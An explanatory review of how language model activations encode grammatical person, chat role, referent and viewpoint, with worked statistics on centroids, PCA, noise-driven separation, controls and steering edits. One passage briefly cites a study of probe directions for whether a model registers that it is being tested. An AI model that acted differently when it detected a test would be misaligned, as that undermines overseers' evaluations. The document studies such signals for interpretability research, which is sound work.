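# The geometry of grammatical person and perspective in language model activations

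## Grammatical person, speaker and viewpoint: what is being measured

A large language model is a program that continues text. For every word or piece of a word it processes, it computes a series of vectors, which are long lists of numbers. Interpretability researchers, who study how such models work internally, compare these vectors across texts to see which differences between the texts correspond to regular differences between the vectors. They have studied several differences related to who is speaking, such as whether a sentence has "I" or "you" as its subject, whether it comes from a chatbot or its user, whether its writer is young or old, and whether a question about it calls for an answer from someone else's point of view.

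Grammatical person, speaker and viewpoint change together in ordinary conversation, which makes them hard to study separately. According to a short project note, *Grammatical Person Representation in Large Language Models* (2025), many analyses struggle to tell user-oriented from model-oriented perspectives because conversations switch frequently between "I" and "you". The note's question is whether models encode grammatical person linearly (roughly, as a shift in one fixed direction), and it reports no results. Far more experiments have studied the neighbouring properties, but identifying which property each one measured takes some care.

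### Tokens, layers and activations

A model first splits its text into tokens, which are common words, pieces of rarer words, or punctuation marks. Each token in the vocabulary has a starting vector, its embedding. The model passes these vectors through a stack of layers, and each layer adds its output to the vector at each position. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call this running sum of the embedding and layer outputs the residual stream. It has hundreds of dimensions in small models and up to tens of thousands in large ones.

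A layer makes two additions. In slightly simplified notation, the equation that *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models* (2026) gives for one token position is

h(k) = h(k−1) + a(k) + f(k)

where h(k) is the vector after layer k, a(k) comes from attention and f(k) from a feed-forward network. Only attention moves information between positions. It draws on the vectors at the current token and at all earlier tokens, as *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (2026) sets out, while the feed-forward network works on each position separately. After the last layer the model converts the final vector into a probability for every token that could come next.

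An activation, or hidden state, is the vector at one token after one layer. In *Where Is the "Self" of a Large Language Model?*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) studied 25 models with downloadable weights. One of them, Qwen3.8-27B, has 64 layers, so it produces 1,280 activations for a 20-token message. Experimenters therefore have to choose which activations to examine. Some use those at the last token of a sentence, since attention may have carried information there from the earlier words. Li and colleagues use the tokens of a message and also the position where the reply begins. For GLM-5.3-Flash, which has several residual streams, they fitted directions separately for each stream.

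The word "I" starts from the same embedding wherever it occurs, so any information about the speaker that its activations carry in later layers can only have come from earlier tokens, through attention.

### The chat format

A chat with a model is also one long text, which Hugging Face's programming guide *Chat templates* describes as "still just a sequence of tokens". The program that runs the model keeps the conversation as a list of messages, each with a role and content. User messages come from the user, Assistant messages come from the model, and a System message, usually at the start, contains instructions for how the model should act. A template turns the list into a single string and adds control tokens that mark the structure.

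The guide compares the templates of two models built on Mistral-7B. Mistral-7B-Instruct encloses the user's messages in markers and leaves the assistant's replies unmarked, while Zephyr-7B opens every message with a marker for its role. Moving a text from a User to an Assistant message therefore changes different tokens in different models. To get a reply, the program usually ends the string with a marker that opens an Assistant message. Without this marker, some models continue the user's message instead of answering it.

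A role is therefore a label that whoever controls the program can attach to any text. Li and colleagues use this to compare a model's activations when the same text is placed in an Assistant, a User or a System message. They note that the model need not have generated the text that appears in its own role.

### Who "I" and "you" pick out

Grammatical person distinguishes the speaker, the addressee and anyone else in pronouns and verb forms. ÚFAL's *The person grammateme*, a page from a manual for annotating Czech, lists three values: first person for the speaker, second for the hearer and third for what they talk about. A verb form can mark person without a pronoun, as in Czech "už jdu" ("I am coming"), which has no separate word for "I".

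Philosophers class "I" and "you" as indexicals, expressions whose reference can shift from one context to the next. The most influential account is David Kaplan's, described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Indexicals*. Kaplan distinguishes a word's character from its content. The character is a constant rule that determines the word's content in each context. For "I" the content is the agent of the context, and for "you" it is the addressee. The content of "I" is therefore Mary when Mary says it and John when John says it, and that person is the pronoun's referent.

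Kaplan uses the term "agent" rather than "speaker" because, on his theory, a sentence has a content even in a context where nobody utters it. The term suits chat experiments, where "I" in an Assistant message refers to the assistant even if a researcher typed it.

Schlenker (2010), in *Indexicals*, explains the difference between "she" and "I" or "you" by what a hearer has to know. For "I" and "you", it is enough to know who is talking to whom. For a "she" with no antecedent in the conversation, the hearer also needs to know whom the speaker intends to refer to, which pointing may reveal. If there is an antecedent, it supplies the referent. Once a conversation has established that "she" means the user's sister, the user and the chatbot can both write "She is tired" about the same woman, whereas "I am tired" is about whichever of them writes it.

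A third-person pronoun can also refer to the speaker, however. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of John, who sees an unhealthily thin customer in the mirror of a pizza parlour and says "I want him to eat a large slice of pizza". The customer is John himself, so "him" refers to the speaker.

In a chat between one user and one assistant, the rules for "I" and "you" give four cells. The entries show who is tired.

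| | In a User message | In an Assistant message |
|---|---|---|
| "I am tired" | the user | the assistant |
| "You are tired" | the assistant | the user |

"The assistant" means the participant with that role in the chat format. This definition does not settle whether anything inside the model corresponds to that participant.

Here, any two of pronoun, role and referent determine the third, so any two cells differ in exactly two of these factors, and no single pair of cells isolates one. Moving "I am tired" from a User to an Assistant message changes both the role and who is tired. Replacing "I" with "you" in the same role changes both the pronoun and the referent. Keeping the same referent requires changing both the pronoun and the role, from the user's "I" to the assistant's "you".

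Using all four cells works better. Comparing the average of the two "I" cells with that of the two "you" cells balances role and referent, and comparing the two cells about the user with the two about the assistant balances pronoun and role. If we code pronoun and role each as +1 or −1, the referent is their product, which affects whether a linear method can read it.

The table doesn't cover quoted speech. If the user writes 'She said, "I am tired"', the user is the speaker of the whole sentence and the pronoun is first person, but the tired person is neither the user nor the assistant. In English indirect speech, "I" refers to the person making the report, so if Smith says "I am hungry" and Jones reports "Smith said that I am hungry", the report is false. Some languages, including Amharic, allow a first-person pronoun in such a report to refer to Smith.

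The quoted sentence (She said, "I am tired") is a hard but useful test case because it separates the pronoun from its usual referent. If activations depend mainly on the pronoun, the quoted sentence should lie close to the user's own "I am tired"; if they depend mainly on the referent, it should lie closer to "She is tired". The result may also depend on which token's activation is measured. In the reversed order ("I am tired," she said), the speaker is identified after the pronoun, so the activation at "I" cannot contain the speaker's identity unless earlier text has revealed it.

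### Five properties that an experiment might vary

Studies in this area have changed, or were meant to change, five properties, including pronoun and role. The same short sentence can illustrate all five.

| Property | A comparison that varies it | What stays the same |
|---|---|---|
| Grammatical person | A story about Anna has "I am tired" in one version and "She is tired" in the other | Anna is the tired one |
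| Role | "I am tired" as a User message and as an Assistant message | The wording |
| Whose trait it is | The user quotes "You are tired" as a remark to the assistant, or as a remark to a coworker | The quoted words and the role |
| Speaker attribute | "I am tired" from a user of twenty and from a user of seventy | The sentence and the role |
| Viewpoint | Anna says "I am tired" out of a colleague's hearing; a question about her then calls for an answer from what she knows, or from what the colleague knows | The sentence and the facts |

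Ferrara (2026), in *All Quiet on the Neural Front*, similarly varied whose trait it is. He quoted each of 20 insults and threats in three settings: addressed to the assistant, about to be said to a coworker, and said to the user by the user's partner. The hurtful words stay the same while the target and framing change. To offset the change in framing, Ferrara compared each group with neutral requests in the same framing.

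A speaker attribute is a lasting property of the writer, such as age or gender, and it may show in vocabulary or subject matter without any pronoun. Viewpoint covers physical position as well as knowledge. Some theorists count "left", "behind" and "come" as context-sensitive because they depend on where someone is. A persona is a character that a prompt or training leads a model to speak as, and it can change several of the five at once. For example, an instruction to answer as an elderly sailor introduces an age, a stock of knowledge and probably many first-person sentences.

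Grammatical person is awkward to vary on its own, although it looks like the easiest of the five. Replacing "I" with "he" in "I am tired" gives "He is tired", which also changes the verb form, specifies a gender, and requires the reader to know who "he" is. Other languages combine these features differently. *The Limits of BPE Tokenization in Polish* (2026) points out that a single Polish verb form can mark person, number, gender, aspect and tense, and that a first-person verb in the past tense forces a choice of gender: a woman says "zrobiłam" for "I did" and a man says "zrobiłem". A Polish pair such as "zrobiłam" and "zrobiła" ("she did") can therefore change person while keeping gender fixed, which isn't possible when replacing English "I" with "he" or "she" because "I" doesn't mark gender.

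In natural text, topic also tends to change with grammatical person, because people write about their own feelings in the first person and about other people's actions in the third. *Language Models Act on Hidden Valence* (2026) used first-person passages, many of them about situations specific to humans, to find a direction for valence, the pleasantness or unpleasantness of a state. It suggests second- and third-person passages as an extension. It remains open whether the direction would be the same for passages about "you" or "her".

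Rewriting a whole prompt in a different grammatical person can also change its length, which may itself affect the results. *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (2026), which tested a Qwen model's answers rather than comparing activations, asked the model to detect "thoughts" injected either into itself or into a separate entity called "Chat". The third-person prompt was longer than the first-person one. With a shorter third-person prompt, the detection rate rose steeply, though it often remained significantly below the first-person rate, and the paper treats its earlier conclusion as less certain as a result.

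*Strangers to Themselves* (2026) tested how well a model's answers predict its own behaviour when the final question is about that model and when it is about a generic model. The researchers rewrote the preceding description by hand to remove every "you", keeping the same facts in the same order and the length within 15 percent. The gap in scores between the two questions shrank from 0.08 to 0.01. But the rewrite also lowered the score on the generic question from 0.19 to 0.06, a drop larger than the gap they wanted to explain. They judged that the rewrite had made the prompt worse rather than just removing the effect of "you".

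One remedy is to measure the pronoun's effect on sentences unrelated to the concept being studied. Ferrara compared matched first- and third-person sentences in three open-weight models, measuring how far each sentence's activation lay along a direction for pain. He scored the separation between the two versions by AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen first-person sentence lies further along the direction than a randomly chosen third-person one, so 0.5 is chance level. The AUC was 0.80 to 0.86 for sentences about pain and 0.58 to 0.63 for control sentences about other things. Ferrara attributes that much of the separation to the pronoun alone. Without the controls, a reader could have attributed all of the separation either to grammatical person or to whose pain it was.

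The same doubt applies to all five properties, so the question for the research as a whole is which of them have their own geometry and which only appear to. A property has its own geometry if changing it shifts the activations consistently while wording, topic and the other four properties stay the same. Researchers look for such shifts mainly with class averages, called centroids, and with principal components, the directions along which activations vary most. Either method will produce a direction for "I" versus "he" from almost any collection of text, but that direction may reflect the Assistant role, talk about feelings or the word "am" more than grammatical person.

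## Testing separation with centroids and principal components

Suppose an experimenter has many pairs of sentences like "I am tired" and "She is tired" and wants to know whether a model's activations differ consistently between the two versions. Experimenters usually average the activations for each version, draw a line through the two averages, and check whether new sentences fall towards the expected ends of the line. This test can produce a large separation even from random numbers if it is done carelessly, and principal component analysis, a popular alternative, can fail to show a real separation.

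### From matched sentences to a score

The experimenter first writes each sentence in both first and third person, changing as little else as grammar allows, and sets some sentences aside for the final score. The experimenter then chooses the token at which to compare activations. A comparison at the pronoun means little, because the different embeddings of "I" and "she" would by themselves make the activations differ. The full stop at the end is the same in both versions, so a difference there reflects the earlier words.

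Some researchers average activations over all the tokens instead of using only the last one. In *Rhetorical Questions in LLM Representations*, Yao, Anand and colleagues (2026) compared the two methods when testing whether activations distinguish rhetorical questions from genuine ones. In early layers, both methods gave an AUC of roughly 0.60 to 0.65 along a difference-of-means direction. In deeper layers, the last token generally did better, reaching about 0.8.

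Once the experimenter has fixed a token and a layer, each sentence has one activation. For n first-person sentences with activations h₁ to hₙ, the centroid is

μ(I) = (h₁ + h₂ + … + hₙ) / n

and μ(she) is the same average for the third-person sentences. The difference-of-means direction is w = μ(I) − μ(she). To find where a sentence lies along it, the experimenter subtracts the mean m of all the fitting sentences and projects the result onto w, as in *Beyond Fixed Directions* (2026):

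s = (h − m) · w / |w|

Each sentence now has a single number, s. The remaining question is whether the numbers for "I" and "she" differ by much compared with their spread. Braun (2026), in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, measures this with the discriminability index d′:

d′ = |mean s(I) − mean s(she)| / √(½ [var s(I) + var s(she)])

A d′ of 1 means the class averages lie one within-class standard deviation apart. If both classes' scores are normally distributed with equal spread, a d′ of 1 corresponds to an AUC of 0.76, a d′ of 2 to 0.92 and a d′ of 4 to 0.998. Under the same assumption, Ferrara's AUCs of 0.80 to 0.86 for sentences about pain correspond to a d′ of about 1.2 to 1.5, so the scores for his first- and third-person versions overlapped considerably.

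Braun used d′ to study steering, in which an experimenter adds a difference-of-means vector to a model's activations to change its answers. He compared 36 behaviours in Llama-2-7B-Chat and found that steering worked more reliably for those with wider separation along the vector.

### Why raw centroids look alike

It is tempting to skip the projection and simply compare the two centroids by their cosine,

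cos(u, v) = u · v / (|u| |v|)

which is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles. But activations at one layer usually share a large common part, whatever the sentence. Suppose this common part has length 10 and the two centroids lie 2 apart, at right angles to it. Their cosine is then 99/101, or 0.98, which looks like near-identity. Yet if the within-class standard deviation along the line between them is 0.5, d′ is 4 and the classes hardly overlap.

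Centring subtracts the overall mean from every vector, which removes the part they have in common. *Ablating Archetypes* (2026) found that centring reduced the average cosine between the centroids of automatically formed clusters from 0.362 to 0.002 in the small model Pythia-160m. In *Measuring Collective Semantic Change in Populations of Language Model Agents* (2026), centring reduced the cosine between successive centroids of text embeddings from about 0.96 to between 0.36 and 0.39.

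Centring doesn't improve every comparison. *Readable, Faithful, Used* (2026) measured how well the distances between last-token vectors for 169 demographic groups matched survey data. Centring raised the correlation from 0.19 to 0.30 over all pairs of groups. But it lowered the correlation within the types of pair needed for the study's comparisons, and the paper kept the raw vectors.

With only two classes of equal size, the cosine is useless after centring as well. The centred centroids are w/2 and −w/2, so their cosine is exactly −1, even for random data. *Neural Collapse Is Forbidden* (2026) proves more generally that if K centred centroids have equal lengths, the average cosine between them is −1/(K−1). For first, second and third person this gives −0.5, regardless of what the model has learned. The paper withdraws evidence from its authors' earlier report for this reason. With three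 or more classes, cosines between particular pairs of centred centroids can still be informative. The difference-of-means direction needs no centring, because the subtraction cancels whatever the centroids share.

Comparing individual activations by cosine has the same weakness. Krasheninnikov, Turner and Krueger (2025), in *Fresh in memory*, fine-tuned Llama-3.2-1B on a sequence of datasets about people with made-up names, to test whether its activations for a name would show when it had learned that name. With two datasets, the average cosine at the last token was 0.52 within the first dataset, 0.41 within the second and 0.46 between them. At the token before it, all three were about 0.98. Neither set of figures suggests two separate groups, but classifiers trained on the activations could tell the datasets apart well above chance.

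### What principal components leave out

Principal component analysis (PCA) doesn't use the class labels. It centres the activations, then finds the direction along which they vary most, then the direction of greatest variance at right angles to the first, and so on. Researchers often plot the first two components and look for clusters. Ning, Rangaraju and Kuo (2025), in *Visualizing LLM Latent Space Geometry Through Dimensionality Reduction*, point out that this approach assumes variance corresponds to meaningful structure. They also found that the first token of a text has an unusually long activation vector in GPT-2 and LLaMa-7B, and a few such vectors can obscure the structure among the others.

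PCA can miss a real difference, as in an artificial example where activations vary in only two directions, one for sentence length and one for grammatical person. Length has a variance of 9 and the same distribution in first-person and third-person sentences. Along the person direction, first-person sentences average +1 and third-person sentences average −1, with a variance of 0.25 within each class.

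The variance along the person direction is 1.25, of which 0.25 comes from within the classes and 1 comes from each class average lying a distance of 1 from the middle. Length has a variance of 9, so it is the first principal component and accounts for 9/10.25, or about 88 percent, of the total variance. The two classes are completely mixed along length, and d′ is 0. Along the person direction, the averages are 2 apart and the standard deviation within each class is 0.5, so d′ is 4, and a cut halfway between the averages would classify about 98 percent of sentences correctly.

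In two dimensions the second component would reveal the difference, but in a real model the difference may appear in a much later component. Krasheninnikov and colleagues ran PCA on their activations from the two datasets. The first component explained less than 7 percent of the variance, and the first ten together explained less than 30 percent. The datasets overlapped completely in a plot of the first two components. An overlapping plot is therefore weak evidence that a model doesn't encode a property.

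How much PCA loses depends on how many components the researcher keeps. Yao and colleagues kept 64, and the AUC along their difference-of-means direction changed by less than one percentage point from its value in the full space. With ten dimensions the loss can be serious. *When Cosine Similarity Fails to Reflect Linearly Accessible Structure in Dialogue Models* (2026) compared ten principal components with ten dimensions chosen using the labels, on a task with 30 personas in three models. The dimensions chosen using labels scored 0.14 to 0.17 higher than the principal components, which scored slightly below the full activations. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability methods, also finds that PCA generally performs worse than simple methods that use labels.

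Some studies apply PCA to centroids rather than to individual activations. This requires labels to form the averages, and it gives much higher figures for explained variance. Krasheninnikov and colleagues also trained a model on six datasets in turn and ran PCA on the six resulting centroids. The first component explained 72 percent of the variance among the centroids and the second about 10 percent, but together they explained only 1.13 percent of the variance among the activations. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) averaged activations for several hundred characters and found that 4 to 19 components explained 70 percent of the variance among the averages, but only 19 to 34 percent of the variance in the model's responses to a sample of real chats.

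### Discriminant analysis and probes

In the length example, the difference of means finds the person direction because the two classes have the same average length. If the first-person sentences were instead 3 units longer on average, the difference-of-means direction would consist of 3 parts length and 2 parts person, and d′ along it would fall from 4 to 1.4.

Linear discriminant analysis (LDA) corrects for this by giving less weight to directions with a large spread within the classes. Its direction is

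w = Σ⁻¹ (μ(I) − μ(she))

where Σ is the within-class covariance matrix, which records how much each dimension varies and how the dimensions vary together. The difference of means, as *A Language Model's Guide Through Latent Space* (2024) notes, is the special case in which the spread is the same in every direction. In the example, LDA divides the length difference by 9 and the person difference by 0.25, so the direction is almost purely person and d′ is 4.1. That is slightly more than 4 because length now helps to predict the class, and LDA makes use of it. The method copes with the noise that length adds, but it can't tell that length is irrelevant to the question.

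A logistic regression probe is a classifier that learns a weight vector w and an offset b from labelled examples, so that σ(w · h + b), a number between 0 and 1, predicts the class. It often separates the classes better than the difference of means does. On questions from Twitter, Yao and colleagues reached AUCs of around 0.85 to 0.9 with such a probe, higher than the best AUC from the difference of means.

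A probe's weight vector may separate the classes better without better describing how they differ. A probe may give weight to one dimension only to cancel noise in another, as *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) explains, so its weights needn't point from one centroid to the other. On the Twitter questions, the cosine between the weight vector and the difference of means was mostly below 0.7. The weights also depend more on the particular examples than the difference of means does. The chain-of-thought study trained each probe five times on overlapping parts of its data, and the two least similar weight vectors had a median cosine of 0.82 in one model and 0.84 in another, compared with 0.99 for the difference of means.

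For a question about geometry, it is usually better to start with the difference of means and then use a probe to check for anything it missed. *The Hallucination Signal Is a Mean Shift* (2026) compared the two methods on true and hallucinated answers. The difference of means alone reached an AUC of 0.834, which captured 78 percent of a full probe's advantage over chance. Removing that one direction from the activations reduced detection to chance.

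### A separation made of noise

With few sentences and many dimensions, it is also easy to find a difference that doesn't exist. Suppose we fill 40 vectors with independent random numbers of mean 0 and variance 1. Each vector has d = 4,096 dimensions, the same number as an activation in Llama-2-7B-Chat. We label n = 20 of them "first person" and the other 20 "third person".

Averaging n random numbers reduces their variance to 1/n, so each coordinate of a centroid has variance 1/n, and each coordinate of the difference between two centroids has variance 2/n. Adding up all d coordinates gives the difference an expected squared length of 2d/n. Here that is 8,192/20, or about 410, and the length is about 20. Since the line of projection runs through both centroids, the projected averages are also about 20 apart. The spread of the vectors around their own centroid has nothing to do with this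 line, so the standard deviation along it remains about 1. Hence

d′ ≈ √(2d/n) ≈ 20

on the vectors that produced the direction. New random vectors have no tendency to fall on either side, so their d′ is zero apart from sampling error.

Adding a real difference between the classes, with a d′ of 4 along one direction, raises the d′ on the fitting data only from 20.2 to 20.6. On new data, d′ is about 0.8 because most of the fitted direction is still noise, but it would be about 3.6 with 2,000 vectors per class. *Neyman-Pearson Classification under High-Dimensional Settings* (2015) cites an earlier proof by Fan and Fan that this accumulation of noise can make even simple classifiers as poor as guessing.

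Methods that fit the labels more closely can produce a more extreme result, an infinite d′. When there are more dimensions than examples, there is usually a direction along which all the vectors of one class project to a single point and all those of the other class project to another. Statisticians call this data piling. According to *Optimal Test-Data Piling in HDLSS Classification with Covariance Heterogeneity* (2022), the direction that puts the two points furthest apart has not been considered a suitable classifier, because it depends too much on the training data.

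Real activations are less extreme because their coordinates are correlated. The formula still roughly holds if d is an effective number of dimensions, (Σλ)²/Σλ², where the λ are the variances along the principal components. With 100 effective dimensions and 20 sentences per class, noise alone gives a d′ of about 3.2, which could easily be mistaken for a real separation like the d′ of 4 in the length example. Pairing sentences such as "I am tired" and "She is tired" also helps, because whatever their activations share cancels when one is subtracted from the other.

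Braun calculated d′ on the same 250 pairs that produced each direction, which inflates the values. At that sample size, the formula would give 5.7 even for unpaired random vectors. The inflation in his results is probably much smaller because his pairs differed only in the final answer token, but his values are still best read as a ranking of the behaviours. He measured steering success on separate prompts, so noise in d′ could not by itself have created the link between them.

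### Controls and their use

These errors call for five controls, which the table applies to the comparison of "I" with "she".

| Control | In practice | Error it can expose |
|---|---|---|
| Held-out templates and verbs | Fit on "I am tired", score on "I missed the train" | A direction that works only for certain wordings |
| Shuffled labels | Swap the labels at random within pairs and repeat the whole analysis | Separation due to noise or to picking the best layer |
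| Matched positions | Compare tokens at the same place in texts of the same length | Separation by length or position |
| Token-identity baseline | Give a classifier the words without the activations | A detector for the word "I" |
| Scores in the full space | Calculate d′ or AUC before reducing the activations to a plot | Differences that a plot hides or exaggerates |

Holding out individual sentences is now routine, but it isn't enough if the same template appears on both sides of the split. The clearest evidence comes from Noël (2026), *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt*, which studied directions meant to show whether a model registers that it is being tested. Noël built each direction from the difference of means between prompts that announce a test and prompts that read like ordinary use, putting the same task text into 36 combinations of such framings. Directions from the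 same combination, fitted on separate halves of the tasks, had a cosine of 0.9995, while directions from different combinations had a cosine of only 0.37. A researcher who used a single framing would have seen an almost perfectly stable direction and no sign that another wording would give a different one.

Bedoui, Greene and Cherkaoui (2026), in *Auditing Framing-Sensitive Behavioral Instability in Large Language Models for Mental Health Interactions*, used several of the controls together. They wrote 653 requests for emotional support in six framings and trained probes to predict whether the model's reply would be restrained or would read more into the message. They kept all versions of a request on the same side of the train-test split. The probes scored 0.50 to 0.52 with shuffled labels and 0.73 to 0.83 on a framing absent from their training. A classifier given only the prompts' words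 scored 0.89 to 0.94. The probes evidently learned something that carries over to new framings, but crediting that to the activations would require testing the word classifier on unseen framings too.

Centroids need the same checks as probes. *The Shape of Wisdom* (2026) built centroids from questions to which a model gave the same answer, but such questions also tend to share a type of fact and a wording. With a check for the type of fact, the centroids still identified 91 percent of answers in Llama-3.1-8B, compared with 94 percent without it. To check for wording, the paper also tested centroids built from plain questions on reworded ones.

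Repeating the whole procedure with shuffled labels shows how high it can score when the labels are unrelated to the activations. *To See or To Please* (2026) trained probes to tell whether a model had received a real image, and they scored 0.99 or more. Probes trained with random labels on the same kind of activations scored no higher than 0.53 at any layer of the three models tested.

The shuffled analysis has to repeat every choice made in the real one, including the choice of layer. With 200 test sentences, the accuracy of a useless probe varies by about 3.5 percentage points around 50 percent, and the best of 64 independent probes would reach about 58 percent. The real effect of choosing the best layer is smaller because neighbouring layers resemble each other, but measuring it requires repeating the choice on shuffled labels. *Excess Separability* (2026) therefore recalculates the score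 at every layer for each shuffled set of labels and takes the highest. *Do Knowledge and Reasoning Oriented Benchmarks Induce Stable Representation Signatures in LLMs?* (2026) does the same with its best result. It shuffles labels between whole tasks rather than single examples because examples from one task resemble each other.

To match positions, Krasheninnikov and colleagues gave every made-up name in an experiment the same number of tokens, so each test question also had the same number. Researchers can't do this with natural text, so length may affect their results. Yao and colleagues ranked the same Reddit passages along two directions, one from Reddit and one from Twitter. Both were supposed to measure how rhetorical a question is, but the top 1 percent of passages averaged 189 tokens along the Reddit direction and 126 along the Twitter direction.

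Whether a probe's score is good depends on the score a baseline can reach from the words alone, which later sections call the text floor. *How Language Models Choose Sides* (2026) predicted which of two conflicting instructions a model would follow. Its best probe had a balanced accuracy of 0.97, but a classifier given only the instruction types reached 0.80, and the paper compares the probe with that figure instead of with chance.

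This baseline is unusually strict for grammatical person. The pronoun gives away the class in every sentence, so a classifier that sees the words scores 100 percent and no probe can beat it. A better test is to fit the direction on one set of forms, such as "I" and "she", and score it on another, such as "my" and "her" or Czech verbs without a pronoun. It would also help to compare each pronoun's activation without context with its average activation in real text. *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation* (2026) makes this comparison for tokens in general. If the activations for "I" and "she" differed as much along the fitted direction in isolation as they do in sentences, the direction would probably reflect the words rather than who is speaking.

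Scores in the full space are the easiest control to add, because the researcher already has the activations. Bedoui and colleagues treat their PCA plots, in which the framings partly separate, as illustrations and base their conclusions on the probes. A plot can also make a pattern look neater than it is. The six centroids of Krasheninnikov and colleagues lie on an almost straight line when the horizontal axis is a difference of means, but they form a slight curve when plotted on their own first two principal components.

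## What "linear" and "orthogonal" mean for activations

A high AUC is not enough to show that a model represents grammatical person linearly, or that it represents person and role independently. Researchers often make the first claim when a direction separates "I" from "she" and passes all five controls, and they may add the second if that direction is also at right angles to the one for role. But "linearly" has at least four meanings in this literature, and right angles are much less remarkable in thousands of dimensions than in two.

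The first statement is an instance of the linear representation hypothesis, according to which neural networks represent features of their input as directions in activation space. Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, counted 447 new papers using the term in 2025, compared with five in total up to 2022. In the strong version, every feature a network uses is a direction. The days of the week are a counterexample, because *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (2024) found that models arrange them in a circle, which takes two dimensions. In the weak version, only some features are directions. This is almost impossible to refute, because anyone can say that a feature which fails the test wasn't one of them. Lee and colleagues therefore want each claim to specify one model, one layer, one feature and one set of texts.

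### Four claims and how they come apart

Even with all of these specified, "the model represents grammatical person linearly" could mean any of the following.

| Claim | What it asserts about "I" and "she" |
|---|---|
| Readable | For some weights w and offset b, w · h + b is positive for "I" and negative for "she" |
| Constant offset | Changing "she" to "I" adds the same vector v to the activation in every sentence |
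| Transfer | A direction found in some contexts also separates the two forms in new ones |
| Edit | Adding the direction to activations makes the model behave as if the pronoun had changed |

Park, Choe and Veitch (2023), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*, distinguish three of these, which they call measurement, subspace and intervention. They don't list transfer separately because their subspace definition already covers every pair of words that differ in the concept.

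A property can be readable from activations even if changing it doesn't shift them by a constant offset. For example, in a two-dimensional activation space, changing "she" to "I" might always move the second coordinate from 0 to 1, but move the first by −5 in sentences about feelings and by +5 in sentences about travel. The second coordinate would separate the pronouns perfectly, although the two offsets, (−5, 1) and (5, 1), have a cosine of −0.92.

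A constant offset doesn't guarantee that a linear probe will work either. If first, second and third person lay at 1, 2 and 3 on a line, changing first to second person would always add 1. But no linear probe could pick out second person, because no single cutoff separates 2 from both 1 and 3. A non-linear probe could, by checking whether the value is close to 2.

Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, prove that this gap is large in general. They assume that an activation is a sum of feature vectors, each multiplied by the strength of its feature. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026) makes the same assumption, written as f(x) = Az(x), where the columns of A are the feature vectors and only a few entries of z are nonzero for any one text. If there are m possible features and at most k occur in a text, a non-linear method can recover them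 all from about k log(m/k) dimensions. Linear probes need a number of dimensions that grows roughly as k². If texts had ten times as many features at once, a non-linear method would thus need about ten times as many dimensions, and linear probes close to a hundred times as many.

A probe that reads a property in one context may fail in another because it relies on something that merely accompanies the property. Park and colleagues give an example: if the French texts in a collection are mostly about men, a probe for French may partly detect men. Similarly, if most first-person sentences in the training data are Assistant messages, a probe for "I" can score well by detecting the role, and it will then fail on a user's "I". A constant offset would transfer by definition, but experimenters can only check that it is constant in the contexts they test. Noël's directions, for example, changed with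 the framing of the prompts.

Editing a property may not affect the output even when a probe can read that property from the activations. For example, a probe may read the pronoun perfectly from a dimension to which every later layer gives zero weight. Lee and colleagues describe this as a difference between forming a representation and using it. Conversely, natural activations might never vary along a direction that later layers would respond to. Adding that direction might make the model switch to "I", even though a probe trained on ordinary text would find nothing there.

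### Editing activations

Steering with c times a vector v changes an activation h to

h′ = h + c v

Another kind of edit removes the component along the direction, where v̂ is v divided by its length:

h′ = h − (h · v̂) v̂

An experimenter can also replace that component with its value g · v̂ in the activation g from another text:

h′ = h + [(g − h) · v̂] v̂

Replacing a component gives the most specific prediction. Suppose an Assistant message contains "I am tired", a later question asks who is tired, and v is a candidate direction for the pronoun's referent. The experimenter replaces the component along v with the one from the same sentence in a User message. If the model uses v for the referent, its answer should change from the assistant to the user, and the rest of its behaviour should stay the same. Changes of the same size along random directions serve as a control, because a large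 enough change in almost any direction will affect the output.

Yao, Li and Liu (2026) point out in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* that steering depends on the vector's length, while removal depends only on its direction. The two edits therefore support different claims, even when they use the same difference of means. The multiplier c is also hard to compare across studies, because some methods standardise the length of their vectors and others leave it as measured. One remedy is to express the steering strength in standard deviations of the activations along the vector's direction.

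### Why the referent needs an interaction

The chat table shows a fifth way that one of these claims can be true while another is false, and it matters more for the geometry of grammatical person than the other four. The model is the referent of "I" in an Assistant message and of "you" in a User message. A model could therefore have one constant offset for the pronoun and another for the role, and a linear probe still couldn't read the referent.

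To see why, take any score that adds a number for the pronoun to a number for the role, s = f(pronoun) + g(role). Adding up the scores of the two cells about the model gives

s(I, Assistant) + s(you, User) = f(I) + f(you) + g(Assistant) + g(User)

and the two cells about the user have exactly the same sum. To read the referent with a cutoff t, the score must be above t in both cells about the model, so their sum must be more than 2t. It must be below t in both cells about the user, so their sum must be less than 2t. The sums are equal, so this is impossible. The same argument applies if the cells about the user have the higher scores. The best such a score can do is to classify three of the four cells correctly.

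If each activation is a constant plus a pronoun vector plus a role vector, every linear probe gives a score of this form. Reading the referent therefore requires a further vector, an interaction, and the four centroids show whether there is one. With A for Assistant and U for User, the two main effects and the interaction are

P = [μ(I,A) + μ(I,U) − μ(you,A) − μ(you,U)] / 4

R = [μ(I,A) + μ(you,A) − μ(I,U) − μ(you,U)] / 4

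Q = [μ(I,A) + μ(you,U) − μ(I,U) − μ(you,A)] / 4

P is half the difference between the average "I" cell and the average "you" cell, R is the same for the roles, and Q is the same for the referents. If m is the average of all four centroids, p is +1 for "I" and −1 for "you", and r is +1 for Assistant and −1 for User, then each centroid is exactly

μ(p, r) = m + pP + rR + prQ

A probe with weights w can separate the four centroids by referent if and only if |w · Q| is larger than both |w · P| and |w · R|. Such a probe always exists when Q points partly outside the plane of P and R, because w can then be orthogonal to P and R but not to Q. No such probe exists if Q is zero, and there may be none if Q is short and lies within that plane. In practice, an estimate of Q is never exactly zero. If each cell held 20 vectors of the random numbers used earlier, in 4,096 dimensions, the estimate would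 have a length of about 7, so the probe has to be tested on new sentences.

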